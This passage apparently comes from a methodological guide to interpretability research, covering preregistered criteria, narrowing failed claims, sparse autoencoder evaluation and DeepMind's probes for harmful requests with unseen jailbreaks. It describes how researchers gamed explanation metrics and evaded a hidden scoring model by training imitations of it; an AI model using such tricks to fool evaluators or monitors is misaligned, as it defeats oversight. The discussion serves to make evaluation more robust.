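None of this shows that the language models used the shortcut. The models rarely followed the middle-token rule on the few examples where it gave the wrong answer. Chen also ran a preregistered test of whether the shortcut changes which features score best, using another scorer, Jev, on 49 features. Jev's scores on the stored passages correlated more closely with its scores on passages without the shortcut (0.73) than with the shortcut itself (0.51), so the verdict on harm to the rankings was "not shown". Chen acknowledges that the test had no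 positive control on real data, so it could have missed a partial reordering.

Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the features' real activity on the passages without the shortcut. The correlation fell to 0.013 when explanations were shuffled between features, which is good evidence that Jev was using the explanations. Chen recommends reporting every score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation.

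### When the criterion becomes a target

Once a criterion is public, researchers can tune a method to it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, gave an extreme demonstration, named after the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They studied two scores for explanations that highlight the important words in a text. If c is the model's confidence in its original answer, then

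comprehensiveness = c(whole text) − c(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = c(highlighted words alone) − c(whole text)

Comprehensiveness measures how much a model's confidence falls when the words an explanation highlights are removed, and sufficiency measures how well its confidence holds up when only those words remain. Higher is better for both. Texts with missing words look unusual, so researchers could train a detector to recognize them and add it to the model. The combined system answered whole texts as before, but it reported no confidence when the highlighted words were missing and full confidence when only those words remained. On film reviews, this raised one method's comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations for whole reviews were the same. Randomly highlighted words scored 0.65 with the detector, higher than the 0.38 that the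 best real method scored without it.

A criterion can lose its value even if nobody cheats. Suppose a researcher trains 20 equally good SAEs and reports the one with the highest TPP score at N = 50, where the average score is 0.094 and the standard deviation between repeat measurements is 0.021. The highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations too high, so noise alone inflates the reported score by roughly 40%.

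Hidden test cases prevent this kind of selection if the researcher gets only one attempt. Someone has to write them, keep them secret and replace them, because each score returned reveals a little about them. Outsiders also can't check them for errors. Hidden cases wouldn't have stopped the wrapper, which worked on unseen reviews because it exploited the procedure rather than particular examples.

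Keeping the scoring model secret may not be enough either. The EVAL-X evaluation uses a separate model to catch explanations that merely encode the answer. Without access to that model's weights, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of it and used them to choose which words to highlight. When they highlighted 50 or more words, their explanations escaped detection.

Using several different kinds of tests makes gaming harder, because a trick that works on one will often fail on another. The wrapper would probably have missed texts in which natural alternatives replaced the important words. But extra tests take more compute and give a true claim more chances to fail. Their results may also conflict. Chanin found that SAEBench's metrics ranked very different SAEs somewhat alike, with an average correlation of 0.44, but the average fell to 0.08 for similar SAEs. The plan therefore has to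 state which test's result will be decisive.

The easiest remedy is to report the score of a trivial method. The truth probe's plan could require the probe to beat the rule "false if the statement contains 'not'" by at least ten percentage points on each topic. This protects only against shortcuts that someone has already thought of. A rule discovered later in the test data would have an unfair advantage over the probe on that data, so the researcher should reserve some statements for testing such rules.

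## Narrowing a claim after a failed test

Suppose a second probe does well on topic B, which shows that the test itself was not at fault. The claim that the truth probe works across topics has then failed. The truth probe still does something, so the researcher can narrow the claim, which means restating it to cover only what the remaining evidence supports.

### Ways to narrow a claim

A claim about a network usually has several parts, and a failed test often counts against only one of them. The researcher can weaken that part and keep the rest.

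| Part of the claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs or models | The probe tells true statements from false ones | The probe does this on the topics in its training data |
| Uniqueness | This is the circuit that picks the right name | This is a circuit that picks the right name |
| Role | This direction is the model's refusal mechanism | Adding this direction changes how often the model refuses the tested prompts |
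| Use | The network uses this neuron to judge sentiment | Sentiment can be read from this neuron |
| Necessity | The model needs these heads to answer correctly | Restoring these heads is enough to bring back the correct answer |
| Location | The model represents truth along this one direction | This direction captures part of how the model represents truth |
| Settings | The circuit reproduces 87% of the behaviour | The circuit reproduces 87% when average activations replace everything else |

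The kind of failure determines which part of the claim has to change. Ablating the sentiment neuron, for example, counted against the claim that the model uses it, but not against the claim that sentiment can be read from it. When Chen and colleagues found a second circuit for picking the right name, the claim had to change from "the circuit" to "a circuit". When probes trained on different data find different directions, the claim about location has to change. Joshi and colleagues note that each direction may capture only part of a representation that spans several dimensions.

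A narrower claim still has to predict something. "The probe works on the 332 topic A statements that it labelled correctly" is true but useless, because nobody could identify those statements without running the probe. "The probe works on its training topics" does make a prediction, which new statements on those topics could contradict. A narrowed claim should therefore be limited by a property that someone could check before seeing the result, such as a statement's topic.

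### From association to counterfactual

Several of these changes move a claim down the causal ladder, which Joshi and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its three rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung can't establish a claim on a higher one. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. In this example, y is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it complies, and h is the model's activations at some layer.

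Association asks whether the activations help to predict refusal:

P(y | h) ≠ P(y)

If a probe accurately predicts refusal from a layer's activations, the researcher can claim that refusal can be read from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might have detected something else, such as violent wording, that affects both the activations and the decision to refuse.

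Intervention asks what happens when the analyst sets the activations to some other value h′:

P(y | do(h := h′)) compared with P(y)

A change in the refusal rate supports only the claim that altering this layer affects refusal on the prompts tested.

A counterfactual concerns a single case, such as whether a model that complied with a jailbreak prompt x₀ would have refused it if its activations had been h′. An average effect isn't enough to determine this. If an edit raises refusals from 50 to 60 out of 100 prompts, it may have turned ten compliances into refusals, or 30 compliances into refusals and 20 refusals into compliances.

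Counterfactual claims about single prompts seem easier to verify than Joshi and colleagues suggest. They describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, but their own codebook counts patching on a single prompt as counterfactual evidence. Unlike a doctor, who can't both treat and not treat the same patient, an analyst can run a network twice on the same prompt and change one activation the second time. Deciding what to hold fixed is harder, as they also note. In GPT-2, backup heads take over when the analyst removes the heads that normally copy the right name, so whether the answer "would have changed" without the main heads depends on whether the analyst lets the backups respond.

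Changing "the circuit" to "a circuit" narrows a claim in a different way, by no longer implying that there is only one. Evidence can be on the right rung of the causal ladder and still fit several explanations, which Joshi and colleagues treat as a separate gap.

### How often wording goes beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how well the wording of interpretability papers matches the evidence. They took 186 claims from 50 papers and gave each claim two ratings from 1 to 3, one for the rung that the method can reach and one for the rung that the wording implies:

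gap = max(0, wording rung − method rung)

"Causally affects" counts as rung 2, while "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" count as rung 3. A paper that reports, based on a probe, that the model "encodes" a property therefore has a gap of 2.

One claim was purely conceptual and had no method to rate. Of the other 185, 99 had a gap (53.5%, 95% interval about 44% to 63%). The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two for 23. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%, and applied papers the lowest, at 35%. Lack of space doesn't seem to cause the gaps, because the rate was 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere.

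These figures measure how a reader could interpret the wording, not whether the findings are wrong. A hedged claim such as "may encode" received the same rating as "encodes", and "the circuit" may just mean the circuit the paper found. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose gap depended only on such conventions, the rate fell to 47.0%. They conclude that the true share is 47–54%, depending on the coding.

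That range is too narrow. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, made the original ratings with some human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus, then rated the same claims from the same codebook, and their gap rates ran from 34% to 66%. The average was 51%, so "about half" is a fair central estimate, but a different rater could have made it a third or two-thirds.

Before seeing the ratings, Joshi and colleagues had also required a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.6. Alpha measures agreement between raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The method ratings passed at 0.66, but the wording ratings failed at 0.56. All seven models chose the same wording rung for only 34% of the claims. Joshi and colleagues reported the failure and appropriately narrowed their claim, describing the agreement as moderate rather than substantial.

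The word "encodes" shows why the raters had difficulty. The codebook puts it on the highest rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. A probing paper that used the word would have a gap of 2 under the codebook and no gap under the checklist. Until researchers agree on what such words mean, a plan should define the ones its claim uses.

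Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to state how a conclusion would change if one of its assumptions failed. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch doesn't activate a parallel pathway that is normally inactive. If the patch does activate one, the claim "this direction drives the behaviour" has to be narrowed to "patching this direction can produce the behaviour". SAE research often assumes that the dictionary recovers the model's own features. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one.

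None of the ten papers in Lin and Liu's audit had a section on such assumptions, and eight fully or partly treated a validation score as causal support. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the counts don't estimate how common the problem is. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but its two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which are unlikely to mention them. The proposal doesn't depend on the audits. A researcher who writes down how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails has written the fallback claim in advance.

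### Five tiers of evidence

Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging claims about circuits, offers a standard set of positions to which a claim can fall back. Its home page names no author. The project last updated its taxonomy in May 2026, and it is unclear how many other researchers use it, so its ratings are best read as one project's judgements. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* defines five tiers:

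| Tier | What the evidence has to show | Example the project gives |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A precise, falsifiable claim and at least one measurement | A probing result with no intervention |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the mechanism changes the behaviour more than removing random components of the same size | Most published circuits |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is also sufficient, affects this behaviour much more than others, and gives consistent results | The greater-than circuit |
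| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the mechanism appears on new kinds of prompts or in another model size | Induction heads, as the strongest candidate |
| Validated (within scope) | The account covers every component, has made a correct new prediction and has tested limits | A toy network trained on modular addition |

A claim has to meet every condition of a tier to enter it. The project also sorts evidence into five kinds: whether the thing named is a coherent object, whether it causes the behaviour, whether the result holds elsewhere, whether the measurements are reliable, and whether the interpretation follows. Each kind sets a ceiling, and the lowest ceiling determines the tier:

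tier = min(ceiling₁, …, ceiling₅)

If the measurements are unreliable, the claim stays at "proposed" however good the rest of the evidence is. Any rule that requires every criterion to pass can hold back a true claim over one unmet criterion, but here the researcher only has to state the claim more modestly rather than reject it.

Two further verdicts are outside the tiers. A claim is underdetermined if the evidence E fits a rival explanation about equally well. Bayes' rule for two hypotheses shows why more evidence of the same kind won't help:

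P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

When both hypotheses make the evidence equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the experiment doesn't change the odds. The project's example is the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a code comment. The circuit might track which variable belongs to which argument, or it might copy from a fixed position. The patching results are consistent with both explanations.

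A claim is disconfirmed if the evidence contradicts it, either because a specific prediction failed or because the apparent mechanism was an artefact of the measurement. The project also counts a claim as disconfirmed if the thing it names can't be separated from something else, for example if a "bias circuit" is indistinguishable from the circuit for knowledge about gender. A disconfirmed claim has to be withdrawn or replaced, whereas an underdetermined one can stay in a paper alongside rival claims.

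The boundary between downgrading a claim and disconfirming it needs to be clearer. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5*, a refuted quantitative prediction moves a validated claim down one tier. Under the general rules, a failed prediction of the mechanism can disconfirm the claim. A researcher who could choose after seeing the result would naturally choose the downgrade. The plan should therefore name the predictions whose failure would disconfirm the claim.

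### Downgrading the indirect-object circuit

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* applies the scheme to the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues described as 26 attention heads that detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one. It rates the circuit "causally suggestive, approaching mechanistically supported". The circuit passes on necessity and sufficiency, and the project rates the account of the heads' roles as strong. The circuit does not reach the next tier partly because nobody has systematically tested whether removing it also damages other abilities. The case study lays out the tests needed in a grid of three circuits by four tasks, and only one of the 12 cells has a result.

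The project says that Miller and colleagues effectively downgraded the circuit by showing that its score depends on the ablation method. By its reading, the score falls from 87% to below 50% under other methods. Miller and colleagues also found scores above 100%, so the score is better described as unstable than as inflated. The downgrade is smaller than it sounds, because the project puts the circuit on the second tier even under its original evaluation. The circuit still passes on necessity and sufficiency, but now only for a stated ablation method.

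Méloux and colleagues found alternative circuits, so the claim must also change from "the circuit for indirect object identification" to "a circuit". A properly narrowed claim would be: "In GPT-2 small, on the sentence templates tested, these 26 heads form a circuit that reproduces 87% of the preference for the right name when average activations replace all the others." None of the later results contradict this claim.

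The project doesn't always follow its own rules, so naming the gaps is more useful than assigning the tier. It states that there are no positions between tiers, yet its verdict is that the circuit is "approaching" the next one. The original 87% had no uncertainty estimate, and it isn't clear whether a result whose reliability is untested should count as unreliable. If it should, the circuit would stay at "proposed". The case study also uses 87% as the drop from removing the circuit, although by its own account 87% is what the circuit recovers alone.

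### Narrowing and rescue

A researcher can nearly always find some weaker claim that fits the data. The danger is that they rescue the original idea by inventing such a claim and then presenting it as if the study had tested it. Mechanistic Validity draws on a related distinction by the philosopher Imre Lakatos between research programmes whose new predictions are confirmed and those that only accommodate facts already known.

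Whether the researcher can assert a weaker claim at once depends on where it comes from. A fallback fixed in advance is safe if the evidence for it is sound, because the result did not influence its wording. A claim that follows from tests already passed is also safe. For example, the whole interval for the truth probe's accuracy on topic B lies above 0.50, so the researcher may say immediately that the probe does better than guessing there, but not that it passed the test.

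A claim invented after the failure is a new hypothesis. Suppose the researcher looks through topic B, notices that the probe got 40 out of 50 statements about dates right, and narrows the claim to statements about dates. If the probe's errors were scattered at random, any given group of 50 statements would have about a one in ten chance of reaching 80%. More than four times out of five, someone who looked at 20 unrelated groups would find at least one that reached 80%. The interval for the whole topic doesn't account for this search, so the researcher needs new statements about dates and a new criterion. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* similarly requires a prediction to be on record before anyone generates the test data.

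The truth probe's fallback claim covered its training topics and any new topic that passed. No new topic passed. The inconclusive result on topic A doesn't support the general claim or an exception to it. The final report could read: "The probe labels 95% of statements correctly on the topics in its training data. It failed on topic B, and the result for topic A was inconclusive." The 95% must be measured on statements that the researcher kept out of training, or the fallback claim has no support either. This wording also stays on the lowest rung of the ladder, because no one has altered the activations to test whether the model uses them.

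*Polymorphism Is Rotation* includes a rule against quietly restating a missed threshold, and one of its own results missed a threshold. Its author, Jordan McCann, described a small network that checks whether brackets match, and set four thresholds for the description. One measured how far the network's outputs diverged from the ideal ones, with a limit of 0.0001. The result was 1.74 times that limit. McCann reported this as a near miss that failed, rather than writing that the description "approximately" matched the network.

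Another two thresholds required predicted and measured effects of altering components to correlate above 0.99. The planned predictor, attribution patching, estimates an effect from the gradient at a single point. Its correlations in five networks ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. McCann replaced it with Integrated Gradients, and the correlations rose above 0.9995. However, Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a straight path from the average activation b to the actual activation a, and the total is simply the difference between the outputs at the two ends:

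∫₀¹ (d/dt) f(b + t(a − b)) dt = f(a) − f(b)

This difference is the effect of replacing a with b, which is what the method was supposed to predict, so the new test could fail only through rounding. McCann explains this identity and tells readers not to take the passes as evidence that the description is right. Without that explanation, the new test would have been a standard example of rescuing a claim after a failed test.

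McCann put the description to a real test by applying it to separately trained networks, and the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. That failure led to the hypothesis that such networks compute the same function in rotated coordinates. McCann then tested the rotation on nine separately trained Pythia models unrelated to the bracket network, which is the sort of new evidence a hypothesis needs when it comes out of a failure.

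### An abstract that became narrower

Korznikov and colleagues narrowed the claims of their SAE study between versions. In the February 2026 abstract, they wrote that "SAEs recover only 9% of true features" in artificial data and that SAEs "fail at their core task". They concluded that SAEs in their current state do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms. But the first version's appendix already contained much better results for TopK SAEs.

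The abstract on the website of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, instead says that "three out of four" SAE architectures recovered only 7–9%. The conclusion also now says that current metrics are not enough to certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features, and it offers the random baselines as a protocol for future evaluations.

| Part of the claim | First abstract | Later abstract |
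|---|---|---|
| Which SAEs recover few features | SAEs | Three of four architectures |
| What the results count against | SAEs in their current state | Current evaluation metrics |

The results in the first version already supported the narrower wording, so neither change needed new experiments, and the revision counts as narrowing the claim rather than rescuing it. The first version had instead attributed TopK's success to the artificial data, but the same doubt would apply to the failures of the other three architectures.

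The later abstract still overstates the result by saying that the random baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. People who read only an abstract can get a different claim depending on which version they saw, and most of them won't see a correction in an appendix.

### When to retire a method

A failed test usually counts against the claim, not the method. The truth probe's failure on topic B is no reason to give up probing, since a second probe succeeded on the same statements. A failure casts doubt on the method when it would have happened whatever the claim was. For example, the faults in the two SAE benchmark metrics that Chanin rejects would affect any SAE scored with them. Earlier conclusions that rest only on those scores lose their support, but they could still be true, and another metric may support them.

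McCann's results suggest retiring attribution patching only for some uses. It also failed on a Pythia model, where its predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with the measured effects. That is a good reason not to use it to predict the effect of replacing activations with their averages in fully trained networks like these, but it is weaker evidence about other uses, such as ranking components before a more careful test. The replacement method isn't a real substitute either, because McCann's version evaluates 32 points for each component, and an analyst could run the ablation itself with that much computation.

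Researchers disagree most about SAEs. After results like those of Korznikov and colleagues, and Google DeepMind's decision to move away from SAEs, some have concluded that the whole approach doesn't work. agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, calls this an overcorrection. Joshi and colleagues also see the failure of SAE-based probes on unfamiliar data as a reason to constrain and evaluate SAEs better, not to discard them.

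The evidence favours dropping the claim that good scores show an SAE has found the model's own features before dropping SAEs themselves. SAEs can still be useful for suggesting hypotheses, because a false suggestion does little harm if a later test rejects it. They would not be worth using even for this if simpler methods produced better hypotheses for the same effort.

A plan can specify in advance when to abandon a method, as well as the threshold for a claim. For the truth probe, the researcher might agree to abandon the training procedure, not just one probe, if new probes trained the same way fail on at least three of five new topics. A topic would count only if a probe trained directly on it succeeds. Without such a rule, someone attached to the method can treat every failure as a problem with a particular claim rather than with the method.

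## Reporting negative results

A failed test is useful to other researchers only if they hear about it and can tell what failed. If a paper reports only that a probe "did not generalize", they can't tell how far it fell short or whether the test could have detected a working probe.

A full report on the truth probe might look like this, supposing that the second probe reached 90% accuracy on topic B and that the researcher noticed the result for dates afterwards:

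| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion as frozen | Pass on both new topics, with the whole 95% interval at or above 0.80; date and location of the plan |
| Result | Topic A: 0.83 (0.793 to 0.867), inconclusive. Topic B: 0.71 (0.666 to 0.754), fail |
| Exclusions | Six duplicate statements, replaced before the probe ran |
| Deviations from the plan | None |
| Later analyses | 40 of 50 statements about dates correct on topic B (exploratory) |
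| What failed | The general claim; the second probe's result supports both the test and probing as a method |

The last entry takes the most judgement, because a false claim, a poor method and a faulty measurement can all produce the same negative result. If the measurement was faulty, the original question is still open and someone should test it again.

### Sparse autoencoders and harmful requests

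In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that probes built on SAE features did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests. The team reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals later, they should already make something new possible. It looked for an objectively scored task that people outside interpretability cared about and on which SAEs might have an advantage.

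The team chose the task of detecting whether a prompt asks for something harmful, even when the prompt contains a kind of jailbreak missing from the training data. A linear probe uses all of the activations, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts. The team expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to rely on concepts such as danger or violence, and therefore to generalize better to new jailbreaks.

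The probes read activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The team trained them on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with different jailbreaks. Some test prompts were deliberately misleading, such as a harmful request that the model only had to repeat in capital letters.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Probes on a single SAE feature could not even fit the training data. Probes on about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

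The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This lowered the AUROC by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt, but by 0.048 on new ones (0.039 after the training on chat data). The SAEs had therefore lost information the probes needed.

SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. It separated them because only the harmless training prompts included questions. The team removed this and similar differences before training the final probes. Removing them also helped the linear probe, so the comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed.

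The team had a reasoned argument for its choice of task, but this was not a formal preregistration. It hoped that SAEs would beat the linear probe, or at least come close while working differently, but it gave no figure for "close". The probe also performed so well that the test could show SAEs falling short but had almost no room to show an advantage. A pilot run of the probe would have revealed this before the team committed to the task.

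### Why the team changed course

Smith and colleagues called the probing results disheartening but said these results alone were not enough reason to change course. Other studies had found SAEs disappointing for removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour, and the few clear successes were mostly on narrow or contrived tasks. Because of this combined evidence, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, though it kept SAEs as a tool and said that others should still work on them.

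The closest parallel is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), which tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had other tools. It covered 113 classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. For each task, the researchers trained five standard kinds of classifier, picked the one with the best validation score, and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the options and repeated the selection. If SAEs were useful, the test score should have risen. This design also prevents researchers from trying many SAEs and reporting whichever did best on the test data.

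With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions, so they also tried small training sets (some with only two examples), unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes had no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. In one case, a feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

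They also showed how a weak baseline can make a method look successful. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, but fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak baseline may explain why Anthropic earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. Anthropic's result also came from a single dataset.

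A reader commenting on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the study, objected that Kantamneni and colleagues used the same layer for every task, when a model might represent a concept with a few clean features at some other layer. Ordinary classifiers can make up for a poor choice of layer by combining many weak signals, but a probe limited to a few features can't. Someone who replied agreed in principle but doubted that this made a big difference. Repeating the comparison with several layers to choose from would settle the matter.

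The two studies are also not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. The studies also relied mainly on closely related SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, though Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on a Llama model. The agreement between the studies is therefore good evidence about those SAEs but weaker evidence about SAEs in general.

### Did the test bear on the claim?

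Sam Marks, one of the developers of SHIFT, argued that Google DeepMind's experiment did not test the claims it was supposed to. Nanda had written that people originally hoped SAEs would find unknown concepts, represent them crisply and break activations down completely, and that the team had tested the last two hopes. Marks replied that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. If they don't, even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalize better than linear ones. Marks would accept a test in which a person reads the features and decides which ones the probe may use.

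Nanda answered that this experiment was only one factor in the change of course, which also rested on several failed applications, known defects in SAEs and a shortage of convincing successes. People need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAE probes can't. Nanda would have been content if SAE probes had come a close second, but a large gap suggested that the SAE had not found the right concept, either because the model has no such concept or because the SAE failed to learn it.

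Marks is right about the sparse probes. Their failure is good evidence that these SAEs were a poor tool for this job, but weak evidence about whether SAE features are crisp. Smith and colleagues concede much of this, saying that in hindsight they are unsure whether even an ideal SAE should have won. For example, "harmful intent" may not reduce to a few concepts, or the SAE may represent accidental patterns just as cleanly as meaningful ones. But Marks's objection does not apply to the probes trained on reconstructions. A complete breakdown of the activations would have kept the information that the linear probe used, so the drop of 0.048 is evidence that the SAEs' breakdown was incomplete.

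A commenter on the post suggested a better test of whether SAEs find the model's own concepts. A linear probe learns what the dataset's makers meant by "harmful". The model may use a slightly different concept, and a feature for that concept would do worse than the probe on the dataset but might better predict whether the model will refuse. The team could have avoided much of this dispute by writing down beforehand which claim each outcome would count against.

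### SAE research in late 2026

Research on SAEs has continued, with more modest claims. A comment on the Google DeepMind post, apparently by a member of the team, compares them to clustering algorithms, which are useful for a first look at a model but usually worse than a supervised method once the researcher has a hypothesis. By the autumn of 2026, researchers were still building tools for exploring SAE features, such as *ESSI* (2026), which searches them by concept. They were also questioning how to evaluate SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats recovery of true features, interpretability and usefulness as separate matters. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) looks for features that hide several meanings or duplicate one another, and cites the 2026 position paper "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns". Nanda also saw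 most of the good applications of SAEs in discovery.

Smith and colleagues noted that a task on which SAEs fail can still be used to measure later progress. The sae-probes metric, which Chanin found to be the most reliable in SAEBench, uses 113 datasets, apparently the ones that Kantamneni and colleagues collected for their negative study.

### Could the probe have seen the effect?

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a language model that chooses one of two paths also represents the path it rejects. Gemma 4 31B read the rules of a small maze and answered A or B. A probe on its activations just before the answer had to pick out a particular state on the rejected path from six candidates. The probe succeeded only if it was right in both versions of a paired problem, so guessing would succeed about 2.8% of the time.

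The preregistered criterion required the probe to beat four baselines, with the whole 95% interval for each difference above zero. If fewer than 180 pairs or fewer than 100 problem families remained after exclusions, the verdict would be "insufficient". Sion excluded 1,009 of the 4,800 test problems because the model had chosen the wrong path or had no clear preference. The main test used 293 pairs from 200 families, and the probe's accuracy was 0.020.

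| Baseline | Accuracy | Probe minus baseline | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the prompt's word vectors | 0.000 | +0.020 | 0.007 to 0.038 |
| Probe trained on shuffled answers | 0.020 | 0.000 | −0.021 to 0.020 |
| Simple features of the text, plus the model's choice | 0.195 | −0.174 | −0.220 to −0.129 |
| Elimination of the other states | 0.020 | +0.001 | −0.016 to 0.020 |

Sion closed the hypothesis as "not met" and retired the test set so that nobody could use it to tune a better probe. The probe had scored only 0.030 during development, but Sion left the criterion unchanged.

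A separate exploratory study then tested whether the probe could have detected the effect at all. The probe couldn't reliably identify even states given explicitly in the prompt, so it could barely distinguish the labels it had to choose between. With better representations of the candidates, a new probe identified the rejected state in 69% of pairs. But a control reached 82% by identifying the state on the chosen path and then picking the only other option. Even a perfect score on the original task would therefore not have shown that the model represented the rejected path.

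Sion therefore built new pairs of problems in which the chosen path stayed the same while the correct answer on the rejected path switched. This time, the probe first had to pass positive controls. It identified a state on the chosen path with 0.886 accuracy, above the required 0.80. On the rejected path it scored 0.521 (0.480 to 0.557), compared with 0.50 for guessing. Sion labelled this result exploratory and did not run a confirmatory test, because even 600 new families would have given only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect that small.

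The measurement failed in the original study, so the study's verdict provides almost no evidence about whether Gemma represents rejected paths. The later result is more informative, although it is exploratory. Sion had required the model to pass a competence test before the study began, but set no such requirement for the probe. If the original plan had required the probe to read a printed label first, the run would have been invalid and the test set would still have been available.

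### A status for every analysis

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) studies whether language models compute values that they never write down, such as a + b in a problem whose answer is a + b − c. An appendix lists about 70 analyses with their outcomes and labels each as preregistered, pilot, exploratory or post hoc. The labels also show when Merin wrote down how to interpret a post hoc result before seeing it.

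Merin's first study of a small model, Ouro-1.4B, needed a score of 0.15 to pass and got 0.118. The next study passed its preregistered threshold on word problems, but Merin had set that threshold at 0.025 after seeing the first result. The appendix says this and adds that the new result would have missed the old threshold, neither of which readers could have learned from the word "preregistered" alone.

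It also reports that one of the study's own tests failed. Merin wrote pairs of problems that differed only in whether they called for addition or subtraction. If the model does the calculation, a probe should read the sum better on addition problems and the difference better on subtraction problems. As a positive control, Merin ran the test just before Qwen2.5-7B wrote the value, where the value must be present. The test missed it because a probe at that point could read even random functions of the two numbers with 99–100% accuracy, so the correct function could not score noticeably higher.

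Merin replaced accuracy with the share of the variation in the activations that each value explained. Merin set the new threshold using 420 simulated cases in which no calculation took place, before trying the test on new positive controls. The test passed in two models and gave no false alarms in 420 further simulations. One planned control did not count because the model answered 78% of the problems correctly, below the required 80%. After learning this, Merin substituted another model and disclosed the change in the appendix.

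Merin then rescored the earlier results. Ouro's activations still favoured the right operation, although the sum explained less than 1% of the remaining variation. In later checks, the new test gave one false positive in another 270 simulations and responded even to values that were present but unused. Merin therefore takes a positive result as evidence that a value is present, not that the model uses it.

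The list of 70 analyses is hard to assess, because readers have to work out which ones the main claims depend on. Marking those few would help. But without the list, readers could not know that the successful test replaced one that had failed.

### A judge that disagreed with itself

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to know whether a language model acting as a judge could tell from part of a solution whether the final answer would be right. Their plan required the judge to give consistent answers first, and they never got as far as testing their hypothesis. They studied judges accessed through commercial services, not the insides of models, but many scores for SAE features also depend on judges of this kind.

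In the first campaign, the judge rated four solutions to each problem, then rated some of them again. The rank correlation between the two rounds had to be at least 0.90, but it was only 0.400. The ratings had hardly changed, with a median difference of 0.0067. But in about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all correct or all incorrect, so there was little difference in quality to rank. The smallest gap between two solutions' ratings was typically about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so tiny changes reversed their order.

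In the second campaign, Zhu and Zhang sent 100 identical requests a day apart and required the same ranking of ten candidates at least 99% of the time. The rankings matched in 78 cases. The top choice matched in 95, and 98.6% of the pairwise comparisons agreed, so a more lenient measure would have made the judge look almost perfectly stable. Their plan ruled out changing the measure, so they reported a failure. In a follow-up, agreement was 80.5% within a day and 80.0% between days, so the instability had little to do with the wait between requests.

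Zhu and Zhang also disclosed the runs they had discarded, including one in which a software error left no valid responses, and admitted that they froze part of the second plan after seeing two development results. In total, they attempted 52,988 requests. They did not measure the judge's consistency before choosing the thresholds, and they estimate that a pilot with about 2% as many requests would have shown that neither threshold was achievable. Their hypothesis remains untested because the failure was only in the measurement.

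### Why failures go unpublished

In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had found SAEs unhelpful on a practical task. Unpublished failures distort the record even if every published result is honestly reported. If 20 teams each test SAEs at the 5% level on tasks where SAEs offer no advantage, there is a 64% chance that at least one team finds an advantage by chance. If only successes are published, readers will see any such false positive and none of the failures.

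Part of the reason is that researchers want their methods to work. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, lead authors Subhash and Josh say they repeatedly found promising results for SAEs that disappeared once they built a strong baseline. They found this discouraging because they "really wanted SAEs to win", and only later saw a rigorous negative result as a contribution.

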